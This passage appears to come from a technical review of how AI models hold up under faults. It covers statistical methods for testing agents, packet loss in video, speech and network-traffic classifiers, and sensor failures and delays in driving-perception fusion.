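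AgentAssay weakens the test by reporting a failure only if the observed fall is also at least as large as the smallest fall the tester cares about. If that minimum is 10 percentage points and the true fall is exactly 10, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time, so the test would detect the fall in only about 50% of cases instead of 90%. Setting the minimum well below 10 points would avoid most of this loss.

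Cost can limit the number of runs. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, about 3 cents each.

Testing more tasks also makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester checks 50 tasks separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each task as the number of tasks increases.

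### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how well the results fit an 80% success rate compared with a 90% rate.

1. Each success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118.
2. Each failure changes it by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693.
3. If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, the tester stops and reports a fall.
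4. If the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, the tester stops and reports no fall.

Five failures in a row or 20 successes in a row at the start would end the test. According to the formulas for average length, the test would take about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 101 needed for a test of fixed size. The average is highest, at about 80 runs, when the true rate is around 85.5%. Bhardwaj reports needing 78% fewer runs in experiments. An agent that almost never fails would give a reduction of about that size, because it could finish the test in 20 runs.

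This version of the test still depends on knowing the fault-free rate. A tester cannot get the same benefit by repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result, because five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 14%.

### Paired runs

In a paired design, the tester runs each task with and without the fault, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The McNemar test then uses only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed.

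Suppose each of 100 tasks is run once without the fault and once with it, and 90 succeed without it and 80 with it. If the results within each pair are unrelated, about 18 tasks will succeed only without the fault and 8 only with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction 3.8% of the time. If the paired results are closely related, the numbers might be 12 and 2, and the probability would be 0.6%, which is much stronger evidence from the same success rates. In this second case, about 116 pairs would give 90% power to detect the fall, compared with 214 runs per group in an unpaired test.

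Pairing compares each task with itself, so it helps most when tasks differ in difficulty. It helps much less when the same agent succeeds and fails unpredictably on the same task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* paired its rescue and placebo runs by seed. It estimated how many pairs would differ in outcome, and in which direction, and chose 92 seeds. It also fixed the main outcome and the statistical test before looking at the results.

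### Getting more from each run

Recording only whether a run succeeded discards most of the information in it. AgentAssay also converts each run into a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes when comparing pass-or-fail results had zero power.

Under fault injection, an agent can change its behaviour and still handle the fault well. If it receives an error message, tries another tool and completes the task, its fingerprint will differ from those of its fault-free runs. Fingerprints can therefore help testers find runs worth examining, but testers still need to check whether the task succeeded.

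### Missing runs and faults that never arrive

Leaving out failed runs can make a system look more robust than it is. Chang and Fu, for example, could score only the videos that remained readable. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 videos correctly on a good network. On a bad network, only 40 of the videos are readable, and it labels 30 of those correctly. Its accuracy on readable videos is 75%, only 5 points lower, but it has correctly labelled just 30% of all the videos.

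A run can also go missing because of an unrelated problem with the test equipment, and counting it as a failure may then be unfair. The tester can calculate the result twice, once counting all missing runs as failures and once counting them as successes. *Beyond End-to-End Success* gives bounds for its missing placebo results. Dunlavy and colleagues reran any test that produced no output file, and recorded a failure only if the rerun produced none either.

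Testing only tasks that an agent has already solved introduces a different bias. Suppose the agent always solves half the tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. The tester keeps only the tasks the agent solved in one fault-free run. If the agent repeated those tasks without faults, it would solve only 83% of them, because some of its first successes were lucky. A harmless fault would therefore appear to lower success from 100% to 83%. To avoid this, the tester can run the selected tasks again without faults and use the new results as the baseline.

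Runs that the fault never reaches are another difficulty. In a deterministic program, the reference run shows whether the program will execute the affected instruction, so testers can safely leave out faults that can't take effect. With an agent, the tester can't know in advance which tools it will call. He and colleagues count a fault as triggered only once the agent has received the false information.

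Comparing runs that received a fault with runs that didn't can be misleading. In the MCP-Injector tests by Iannillo and colleagues, runs with at least one fault had an average task-completion score of 2.72, compared with 8.15 for the matching fault-free runs. Another 55 runs were due to receive a fault but never did. Their matching fault-free runs averaged only 7.61, and the 55 runs themselves scored lower still, at 6.93, although no fault had reached them.

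Including every scheduled run avoids this selection problem but dilutes the fault's effect. If a fault occurs in only 71% of runs and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, the overall rate falls by about 14 points. It is better to have the injector mark, during fault-free runs, the point where it would have injected the fault. The tester then compares only the faulty and fault-free runs that reached that point. The fault can't affect which runs reach that point because it hasn't yet occurred.

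### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act include certain systems used in employment, education and biometrics. Article 15 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, which appears to cover faults in the input channel. Developers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, developers must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

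The article requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime, and developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article itself doesn't set a maximum failure rate, list the faults to test or specify a number of runs.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

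## Lost packets in video, speech and network traffic

The same packet-loss rate can affect models very differently. Chang and Fu found that 10% loss cut a video classifier's accuracy from 67.2% to 24.5%. In *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2024) found that the same loss rate raised a large speech recogniser's error rate on German only from 4.6% to 5.0%. Much of the difference depends on how the data are packed, how long an error stays in the input and how much of the input the task needs.

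### Keyframes and difference frames

A video encoder stores keyframes whole and stores the difference frames between them only as changes. For each small block of a difference frame, it typically records the location of a similar block in an earlier frame, plus a correction.

Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 100 in the keyframe, and the next two frames change it by +2 and −1. The decoder should produce 100, 102 and 101. If packet loss leaves the pixel at 60 in the keyframe, the decoder applies the same changes and produces 60, 62 and 61. The error of 40 remains until the next keyframe, even though both difference frames arrive intact. If the pedestrian walks to the left, the damage moves with the coat, because the decoder copies the damaged block to the coat's new position.

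A damaged difference frame usually does less harm than a damaged keyframe. It spoils one set of changes, which may be tiny if the scene is still, and the next keyframe comes sooner. Damage can also spread within a frame. Because compressed data form a continuous code, the decoder may be unable to interpret anything after a gap until the code restarts.

Keyframes are also more likely to be damaged because they are larger. The delivery robot sends about 1,290 packets a second. If it sends one keyframe a second, and a keyframe takes ten times as many packets as a difference frame, the keyframe takes about 330 packets and each of the other 29 frames takes about 33. At 1% independent loss, 96% of keyframes lose at least one packet, compared with 28% of difference frames. Nearly every second of video therefore starts with a damaged keyframe. A randomly lost packet affects 19 frames on average,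 or about 0.6 seconds of video, though perhaps only a small part of each frame.

An encoder can limit how far damage spreads by storing keyframes more often. In this example, three keyframes a second would confine any damage to a third of a second but take 46% more data. On a slow link, the extra data could stop some frames from arriving.

### Action recognition over four network links

Chang and Fu first looked for network damage in Kinetics-400, a standard collection of short videos of human actions. In a random sample of 400 videos, they found some with the blocky, moving patches that a damaged keyframe would produce. Models trained on this collection may therefore already have had a little of this damage in their training data.

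They then streamed videos over emulated links, using settings that other researchers had fitted to measurements of real networks. The table shows the accuracy of TSN, a classifier that names the action in a video from eight sampled frames. Something-Something V2 is a collection of short clips whose actions often depend on movement, such as an object moving to the left.

| Emulated link | Packet loss | Megabits per second | Accuracy, Kinetics-400 | Accuracy, Something-Something V2 |
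|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 4.77% | 0.57 | 23.4% | 9.7% |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 0% | 2.64 | 66.6% | 21.0% |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 0% | 3.04 | 68.6% | 18.1% |
| Within India, wired | 0% | 100.42 | 69.4% | 33.4% |
| Original files | – | – | 69.4% | 34.4% |

On Kinetics-400, only the Nepal link greatly reduced accuracy, from 69.4% to 23.4%. Five other classifiers also lost between 39 and 48 percentage points on that link. Making a network deeper gave little protection. Chang and Fu compared versions of one classifier with 18 and 101 layers, and the deeper one was 7.7 points more accurate on the original videos but only 2.7 points more accurate on those from the Nepal link.

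The Nepal link was both slow and lossy, so they also varied one setting at a time on a sample of 2,000 Kinetics videos. Packet loss reduced accuracy much more than low bandwidth did. Losing 10% of packets lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 24.5%, while limiting the link to 0.5 megabits per second lowered it to 61.6%. The full Nepal link reduced accuracy about as much as 10% loss, although its nominal loss rate was under 5%. Its queue held only 14 packets, so it probably dropped many more when video arrived faster than the link could carry it.

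### Damaged pictures and missing endings

Low bandwidth cut off the ends of videos. This barely affected Kinetics-400, where the mobile links shortened a typical ten-second video to about 8.5 seconds, but a slow link often removed most of a shorter clip. Over the Nepal link, the median clip length in Something-Something V2 fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.08 seconds, or a single frame.

Chang and Fu tested TSN separately with packet loss and with only the beginning of each video. HMDB51 and UCF101 are two more collections of human-action videos.

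| Accuracy of TSN | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Kinetics sample | Something-Something sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 59.3% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 35.5% |
| 1% packet loss | 58.5% | 77.1% | 60.4% | 31.3% |
| 10% packet loss | 35.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| 20% packet loss | 24.6% | 32.0% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| First 0.2 seconds only | 46.3% | 74.3% | 55.0% | 11.8% |

Heavy packet loss reduced accuracy on all four collections, but the effect of a missing ending depended on the task. On UCF101, the first fifth of a second was enough for 74.3% accuracy, presumably because many of its actions can be recognised from one picture, such as swimming from a picture of a pool. On Something-Something, the same cut reduced accuracy about as much as 20% packet loss. A single picture of a hand beside a cup doesn't show which way the cup is about to move.

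A link with no packet loss can therefore be as harmful as a lossy one. On HMDB51, the Mexico link reduced the median clip to one frame, and a second classifier scored 37.7% over that link and 43.3% over the Nepal link.

Video captions can lose detail without a large drop in their score. Over the Nepal link, a score based on overlap with human captions fell only from 41.5 to 37.6, but 74.4% of the captions changed. One clip's caption no longer mentioned "a small egg" and said the man was talking about "something", which removes detail but changes few words. However, 48.6% of captions changed even without network damage, so the damage explains at most part of the 74.4%.

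### Why shorter videos improved tracking scores

A tracking model starts with an object's position in the first frame and follows the object through the rest of the video. Chang and Fu scored one tracker by how well its box overlapped the object's true position. It scored 61.6 on videos from a clean link and 25.6 with 10% packet loss. With only the first 0.2 seconds of each video, it scored 91.3.

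The object has hardly moved after 0.2 seconds, so a box that stays near its starting point scores well. In a longer video, the object may turn, disappear behind something or pass through a damaged patch, and once the tracker loses it, every later frame can count as an error. Shortening the video removes those difficult frames from the average.

The tracker appeared to do better on a worse network, scoring 60.9 at 100 megabits per second and 69.1 at 0.12. But the median video, originally 13.1 seconds long, lasted 12.4 seconds on the fast link and 1.5 seconds on the slow one. If every missing frame counted as a zero, the scores would be roughly 58 on the fast link and 8 on the slow one. A robot that needs a pedestrian's position throughout those 13 seconds would be much worse off on the slow link.

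Results were similar for outlining moving objects. One model scored 97.1 on video sent over the mobile links and 96.3 on the original, but the comparison used only one clip, and less than 0.2 seconds of it remained after transmission.

### Videos that could not be opened

To compare the links, Chang and Fu scored only videos that stayed readable on all six emulated links, including two additional wired links. Every link was therefore scored on the same videos, but the scores left out the worst damage.

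Leaving missing videos out of the accuracy calculation inflates the result more when more files are missing. For Kinetics-400, 1,972 of the 17,297 videos were missing after the Nepal link. If the reported accuracy of 23.4% held for all the readable videos and the missing ones counted as wrong, overall accuracy would be about 21%. For Something-Something, 16,310 of 24,777 videos were missing, and the same calculation reduces the reported 9.7% to about 3%.

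In the tests that varied one network setting at a time, a video that disappeared counted as wrong. But these tests used only videos that had survived all six links, so they may underestimate the effect on the full collection.

### Training on damaged video and other defences

A common defence is data augmentation, which adds altered examples to the training data. When Chang and Fu trained a classifier on HMDB51, each clip had a 50% chance of being replaced with a version damaged by packet loss.

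| Packet loss in the test | Ordinary training | Training with damaged clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.1% | 62.6% | 59.9% |
| 1% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 36.9% |

Augmentation raised accuracy by 3 points on videos with 20% loss but lowered it by 4.9 points on undamaged ones. For a system that receives only these two kinds of video, augmentation would raise average accuracy only if more than 62% of them had 20% loss. Adding shortened clips to the training data didn't help with missing endings. A clip that stops before the action begins still has the action's label, so some of these examples teach the classifier to associate the label with footage that doesn't show the action.

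Chang and Fu reduced the videos from 240 pixels high to 96 and trained a classifier at that size. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 57.0% on the Mexico link and from 43.3% to 50.9% on the Nepal link, because smaller pictures need less bandwidth and so more of each video arrived. On undamaged videos, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.4%. Accuracy might fall further for a task that depends on fine detail, such as reading a road sign.

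Switching to HEVC, a newer video format meant to save bandwidth without shrinking the picture, made the results worse. On the Brazil link, the median clip length fell from 1.38 to 0.07 seconds, and accuracy fell from 43.7% to 28.1%. The tests used the default settings, so a better configuration might have performed differently.

They also tried to discard damaged videos. A checksum of the whole file flagged every streamed video, because streaming changes a file's bytes even when it causes no visible damage. A filter based on the classifier's confidence raised accuracy on the Nepal link from 43.3% to 52.1%, but rejected 11% of undamaged videos. The higher figure covers only the videos that passed the filter, so it doesn't mean the system labelled more videos correctly.

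### Packets and phonemes

Speech sent over a network often travels in packets that each hold 20 milliseconds of sound. Many phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish words, last between 50 and 150 milliseconds. An 80-millisecond vowel spans about four packets, and if one is lost, the other three usually hold enough of the vowel to identify it. But the burst of air that distinguishes "t" from "k" can be shorter than a packet, so losing one packet may remove it completely.

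It therefore matters whether losses are isolated or come in bursts. The odds of losing all four packets of the vowel are the same as in the earlier example of four video frames. In continuous speech made up of sounds this long, 10% independent loss would remove a whole phoneme about once every 13 minutes, while the same loss rate in bursts averaging five packets would remove one every 1.6 seconds.

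A listener can often work out a missing sound from the rest of the sentence, and a speech recogniser trained on enough text can do something similar. If the final "t" is missing from "the cat sat on the mat", few words other than "mat" fit. Context is much less useful for a surname or a telephone number, because many other names or digits would be just as plausible.

### Repairing speech for Whisper

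Dissen and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on recordings with missing sound. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A recogniser that gets five words of a 100-word passage wrong, leaves out three and adds two has a word error rate of 10%.

Whisper reads a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The tests replaced the lost columns of this grid with zeros. Dissen and colleagues then put a small neural network in front of Whisper to fill the gaps. The added network has 7.5 million weights, compared with 74 million in the smaller Whisper model they used and 1.55 billion in the larger one.

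Ordinary concealment tries to make speech sound natural to people. They instead trained the front end partly on Whisper's mistakes:

1. The front end receives a damaged spectrogram and produces a repaired one.
2. Whisper transcribes the repaired version.
3. The training program measures how far the transcript is from the correct words and how far the repaired spectrogram is from the undamaged original.
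4. It adjusts the front end's weights to reduce a combination of the two errors, leaving Whisper's weights unchanged.

The training speech was entirely English, but the front end also helped in other languages. The table gives word error rates for German.

| Sound lost | Small Whisper | Small Whisper with front end | Large Whisper | Large Whisper with front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
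| 10% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 23.7% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 60.7% | 27.2% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 141.2% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 10.3% |

The larger speech recogniser was far more robust, but the deeper video classifiers were not. This may be because a larger recogniser has learned more about which words tend to occur together, while a deeper video classifier still receives a picture with the important parts smeared.

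The small model's error rate of 141.2% means that it added at least 41 words for every 100 spoken, because getting every spoken word wrong or leaving it out would account for only 100%. Software that reads the transcript would receive the added words as ordinary text, with no sign of a fault.

On recordings from the 2022 Microsoft competition, Dissen and colleagues compared the front end with tPLCnet, a network trained to conceal gaps in speech. tPLCnet lowered the small model's error rate from 24.0% to 20.4% but raised the large model's from 15.4% to 16.2%. The front end lowered both, to 18.1% and 14.2%. A repair that makes speech sound better can therefore make it harder for a good recogniser to transcribe. The comparison may also favour the front end because tPLCnet predicts missing sound from a short stretch before the gap, whereas a network that processes a whole spectrogram can normally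 use the sound on both sides. This helps with recordings, but a live call would have to wait for the later sound.

Retraining Whisper itself on the same English data made it much worse at Spanish. The retrained small model had an 89.5% error rate on undamaged Spanish audio, compared with 10.3% before retraining and 10.7% for the original model with the front end. Using the front end left the original model unchanged, which preserved abilities that the new training data didn't cover.

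### Spoken-language models at up to 50% loss

A spoken-language model answers speech directly, without a separate program transcribing it first. In *TELEVAL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) played 300 factual questions in Chinese to eleven such models, with 10% to 50% of the speech removed in bursts that followed the Gilbert model. They counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted phrase.

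| Correct answers | No loss | 40% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| StepAudio2-mini | 59.7% | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7% | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3% | 14.3% | 9.7% |

Nine of the eleven models lost less than 7 percentage points even with half the speech missing. StepAudio2-mini had the smallest drop, equal to seven questions, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. SpeechGPT-2.0-preview did much worse, but it also did badly with most kinds of background noise, so its problem isn't specific to missing packets. Li and colleagues report that notable drops began above 30% loss.

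Background voices reduced accuracy far more than gaps did. When several people talked in the background, 5 decibels louder than the question, Qwen3-Omni answered only 18.3% of questions correctly and Mimo-Audio-Instruct 23.0%. The model can mistake background speech for part of the question, whereas a gap only removes information about it.

A spoken-language model can miss half the words in a question about the capital of France and still answer it if it recognizes "capital" and "France". A transcript with the same omissions would have a very high word error rate. These results therefore don't show that such models recognize nearly every word at 50% loss, and they are better evidence about simple factual questions than about dictated addresses or medical instructions, where each word may be needed.

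The length of the gaps also matters. Li and colleagues put one speech frame in each packet and specified loss rates but not the average burst length. At 50% loss, bursts averaging two frames would leave part of nearly every word, while bursts averaging 50 frames could remove whole phrases.

### Traffic classifiers

Network operators use traffic classifiers to identify the type of application using a connection, such as a video call or a game. Because encryption hides the packets' contents, the classifier relies on their size, direction and timing. A lost packet therefore removes one entry from the classifier's input, whether or not the loss damages the user's picture or sound.

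Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested a neural traffic classifier on data with added network faults, without retraining it. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores of all classes, counting rare and common classes equally. A class's F1 score combines the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct with the share of that class it finds. Losing 5% of packets lowered macro-F1 by 0.011, and adding 25 milliseconds of jitter lowered it by 0.025.

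Loss has little effect because the list contains many entries and the classifier needs only some of them. Sharma and colleagues found that the first 20 packets gave most of the performance available from a whole connection, while fewer than five gave very little. At 5% independent loss, a 20-packet connection loses one packet on average and would almost never have fewer than five left. In a related comparison on one dataset, decision trees scored 0.790 with the first 20 packet sizes and 0.721 with the first ten, so halving the list lowered the score by only 0.069.

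Jitter probably did more harm than loss because it changes nearly every time interval in the list, whereas 5% loss leaves 95% of the packets in place. Jitter still did little harm because packet size matters more than timing for this task. The most effective deliberate disguises hid the packet sizes, for example by padding every packet to the maximum size, which more than doubled the data sent.

Real loss would also change the traffic in ways that deleting entries from a record does not. A sender that detects a loss usually resends the data and may slow down, which adds packets and changes the intervals between them. If the loss happens after the operator's observation point, the classifier receives both the original packet and its replacement.

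Both effects are much smaller than the effect of how the researchers divided their data. On one dataset, the same classifier scored 0.992 when connections from the same recording could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.567 when each recording could appear in only one. Each recording contained traffic from a single application, so recognising the recording was enough to identify the application. A classifier could therefore pass a test with 5% packet loss and still fail on a new network.

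### What decides how much a lost packet matters

Packets of the same size can contain very different amounts of useful information. In *Semantic Communication Enabling Robust Edge Intelligence for Time-Critical IoT Applications*, Cavagna, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this with single images, where damage can't spread from one frame to the next. They divided each image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and described each block with 64 numbers. The first number gives the block's average level, and the later ones add progressively finer detail.

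A typical flower picture took 36 packets, and the first two contained the average level of every block. Losing either of these badly distorted the picture, while the loss of a packet of fine detail was often hard to see. If five random packets are lost, there is a 26% chance that they include at least one of the first two. The average accuracy at that loss rate therefore combines many nearly perfect pictures with some very bad ones. Sending the first two packets twice would add 5.6% to the data. If each packet had an independent 10% chance of being lost, this would lower the chance of losing the contents of either of the first two from 19% to 2%.

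Cavagna and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures with some of these numbers removed at random. With five packets missing, this raised one classifier's average accuracy by up to 11.2 points on the flower pictures and 20.4 points on a collection with 256 categories, much more than the 3 points for video. The remaining packets of an image often still contained enough information to identify the object, and the classifier only had to learn to use it, but training can't recover an action that took place in the missing part of a video.

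The three kinds of input also differ in how far an error spreads:

| Input | What one lost packet removes | How far the error spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | Part of one frame | Into later frames, until the next keyframe |
| Speech, one frame per packet | A short piece of sound | No further, if each frame decodes separately |
| List of packet sizes and times | One entry | Later entries move up one place |

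The speech tests probably underestimate how far the damage from a lost packet spreads in some real calls. Dissen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, removed pieces of speech directly, but many telephone codecs use earlier sound to decode what comes next. With such a codec, one lost packet can also distort the sound just after the gap.

The last factor is how much context the task needs. When the answer changes slowly, the model has more chances to find evidence for it. Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *I have vxxx bxx connexxxn!*, tested this with a model that was trained on speech segments of up to 20 seconds and estimates the speaker's emotion five times a second. When less than half the speech was missing, a model trained only on complete recordings did about as well as models trained for the particular loss pattern. Emotion usually lasts much longer than a lost packet, so the remaining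 speech still gives evidence of it.

Training on a very wide range of losses made the model worse on complete speech. Its agreement with human ratings of how excited the speaker was fell from 0.789 to 0.630, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training with mild losses lowered agreement only to 0.769 and still helped when more than half the speech was missing. However, Mohamed and Schuller removed the ratings for the missing moments along with the sound, so the model never had to estimate the speaker's emotion during a gap. A call centre that wants to know when a customer becomes angry would need a test that includes those moments.

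## Failed sensors and late messages in driving perception

A self-driving car has several sensors with overlapping views, so in principle one can compensate when another fails. The cars that recorded nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 short drives, had six cameras and a lidar. Whether the overlap helps during a fault depends on how the software combines the sensors' data.

### One map from cameras and lidar

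A camera records colour, texture and direction but doesn't measure distance. Lidar measures distance accurately but returns only scattered points, which become sparser further away. Many detectors therefore place both kinds of data on one map of the surroundings as seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, describe how a common detector of this type, BEVFusion, works:

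1. One neural network processes the lidar points and another processes the pictures. Each turns its data into features, or lists of numbers.
2. The software projects both sets of features onto a grid around the car. The laser has measured where the lidar features belong, but the software has to estimate the distance of the camera features.
3. It joins the two lists of numbers in each grid cell.
4. Further network layers correct small misalignments and mark the cars, pedestrians and other objects.

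When a camera fails, a wedge of the grid loses its camera features but keeps its lidar features. A single lost frame leaves the same gap for a moment, unless the software repeats the previous frame, which fills the wedge with stale features. When the lidar fails, the system loses all measured distances.

Camera and lidar data captured at different times can place a moving object in two positions, even though no data are missing. If another car crosses the road at 15 metres per second and the camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, the car's camera and lidar features are 1.5 metres apart, or nearly four cells on a grid with 0.4-metre cells. The detector may report the car in the wrong place, report two cars or miss it. Correcting for the motion of the car carrying the sensors aligns buildings and parked vehicles, but not the crossing car.

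### Single and simultaneous faults

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-and-lidar detectors on corrupted nuScenes recordings. They used ten single corruptions, including fog and snow, and six combinations of a camera fault with a lidar fault, each at three levels of severity.

| Fault | Three levels of severity | Effect on object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dead cameras | 2, 4 or 5 of the 6 | Small |
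| Lost camera frames | 33%, 67% or 83% | Small |
| Missing lidar readings in some echoes | 75%, 85% or 95% | Small |
| Missing lidar beams | 8, 16 or 20 of the 32 | Large |
| A camera fault with missing lidar readings | As above | Large |
| A camera fault with missing lidar beams | As above | Among the largest |
| Frozen frames | 20%, 40% or 60% probability | Small at first, large at 60% |

Across all the damage, detectors kept on average between 54.9% (BEVFusion) and 67.2% (CMT) of their normal scores. Accuracy on clean data did not reliably predict how much a detector would keep. Is-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0 out of 100, but kept only 62.1% of it, while CMT's clean score was 72.9.

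Liu and colleagues also tested four models that draw lane boundaries and pedestrian crossings. These kept between 50.3% and 55.9% of their accuracy, and the model that was most accurate on clean data kept the smallest share. Snow lowered their scores the most, from between 62.5 and 74.3 to between 19 and 24, because it hides the road markings and weakens the lidar's reflections.

Most single sensor failures therefore reduce the object detectors' accuracy only slightly, but missing lidar beams and simultaneous failures reduce it much more. This may be because these detectors rely mainly on lidar. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. BEVFusion scored 68.5 with all its sensors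 working, 58.8 with every camera dead and 0.2 with the lidar dead. When the lidar could see only a 120-degree sector, it scored 22.0, about a third of its normal score, which is roughly what it would score if its cameras contributed nothing in the other two thirds of the circle.

Frozen frames did little harm until the probability of freezing reached 60%, so the threshold lies between 40% and 60%. If each frame freezes independently with probability p and the software repeats the last good one, the data are on average p/(1 − p) frames old. This average age grows by more with each step, from 0.25 frames at 20% to 0.67 at 40% and 1.5 at 60%.

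The threshold may also be specific to this test. Essl and colleagues found no such threshold when they tested BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, another damaged version of nuScenes. BEVFusion's detection score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, fell from 70.3 on clean data to 62.8, 53.9 and 46.8 as the timing mismatch grew. A designer therefore can't assume that a mild mismatch is harmless.

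### Training detectors to manage without a sensor

Modality dropout is a training method that removes one sensor's data from some of the examples so that the detector learns to work without it. Essl and colleagues applied it to BEVFusion, retraining only the later layers and leaving the networks that process each sensor's data unchanged. They trained the detector on each example three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. In their main version, the detector averaged the two sensors' features, or passed on one set if the other was missing.

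Mean average precision rose from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras only and from 56.4 to 64.5 with lidar only. It barely changed with both sensors, from 66.9 to 67.4. UniBEV, a different design, still scored much higher with cameras only, at 35.0.

Training with sensor dropout didn't help with timing mismatches. At the three levels of mismatch, the retrained detector scored 62.5, 54.1 and 47.1, almost the same as BEVFusion. The training had removed sensor data but never delayed it, and the software switches to a single sensor only when the other is missing. Late data usually raise no error, so they don't trigger the switch.

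Gating multiplies a sensor's features by a number between 0 and 1, so the network can reduce a sensor's influence without removing it. A gate of 0.1, for example, reduces a camera feature of 8 to 0.8. To protect against a temporary fault, the gate has to respond to the incoming data. In one version that Essl and colleagues tested, the camera's contribution had a single gate whose value stayed fixed after training. Other layers in that version could still respond to the image, and the version scored about one point higher than BEVFusion under timing mismatches.

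Expert routing gives a detector several experts that can each detect objects on their own. Park and colleagues built a detector called MoME with one expert for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. For each possible object, a small network called a router uses the features near that position to select an expert. Park and colleagues trained the experts on intact data and then froze them. They then trained the router to select the expert unaffected by the fault, using examples in which a third had no lidar data and another third had no camera data.

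The table gives mean average precision. CMT's training also used modality dropout, but the three detectors differ in other ways too.

| Fault | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| All cameras dead | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Lidar dead | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Lidar limited to 120 degrees | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 46.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

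MoME outperformed CMT by the most when the lidar covered only part of the scene. Some objects then had data from both sensors and others only from cameras, and the router sent 62% of candidates to the camera expert. MoME barely outperformed CMT when the lidar covered the whole scene with fewer beams.

This design depends on the router. When Park and colleagues removed it and kept the expert answer with the highest confidence, the score on intact data fell to 33.4, because the experts' confidence values weren't comparable. The router and its experts raised processing time only from 270 to 274 milliseconds. But a car at 20 metres per second travels about 5.5 metres in 274 milliseconds, so the result can be out of date by the time processing finishes.

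In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) gave the router an estimate of overall conditions, such as the weather and time of day. Their robustness scores cover weather and strong sunlight. In fog, their detector scored 69.2 and CMT scored 61.4, a gain of 7.8 points. However, Park and colleagues reported 66.3 for CMT in fog and 67.9 for MoME, so the improvement over earlier routing may be closer to one point.

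### Why a short radio delay matters

A parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on one car but not from those on a car coming the other way. In shared perception, vehicles and roadside units use radio to exchange what they detect. They can send raw sensor data, lists of detected objects or, most commonly in recent research, features from the bird's-eye grid.

If a roadside unit reports a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the message takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, the car will have moved 6 metres by then. A typical car is about 4.5 metres long, so the reported position no longer overlaps the real car.

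Much shorter delays can also turn a correct detection into an error. Tests usually compare the predicted box with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a 4.5-metre car moves s metres forwards during the delay, this overlap is (4.5 − s)/(4.5 + s). At 20 metres per second, the overlap falls below 0.7, a common strict threshold, after 40 milliseconds and below 0.5 after 75 milliseconds.

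If the message carries an accurate timestamp, the receiver can correct for its own movement and the sender's, but it still has to predict how every other moving object has changed position.

### Measurements on a real radio link

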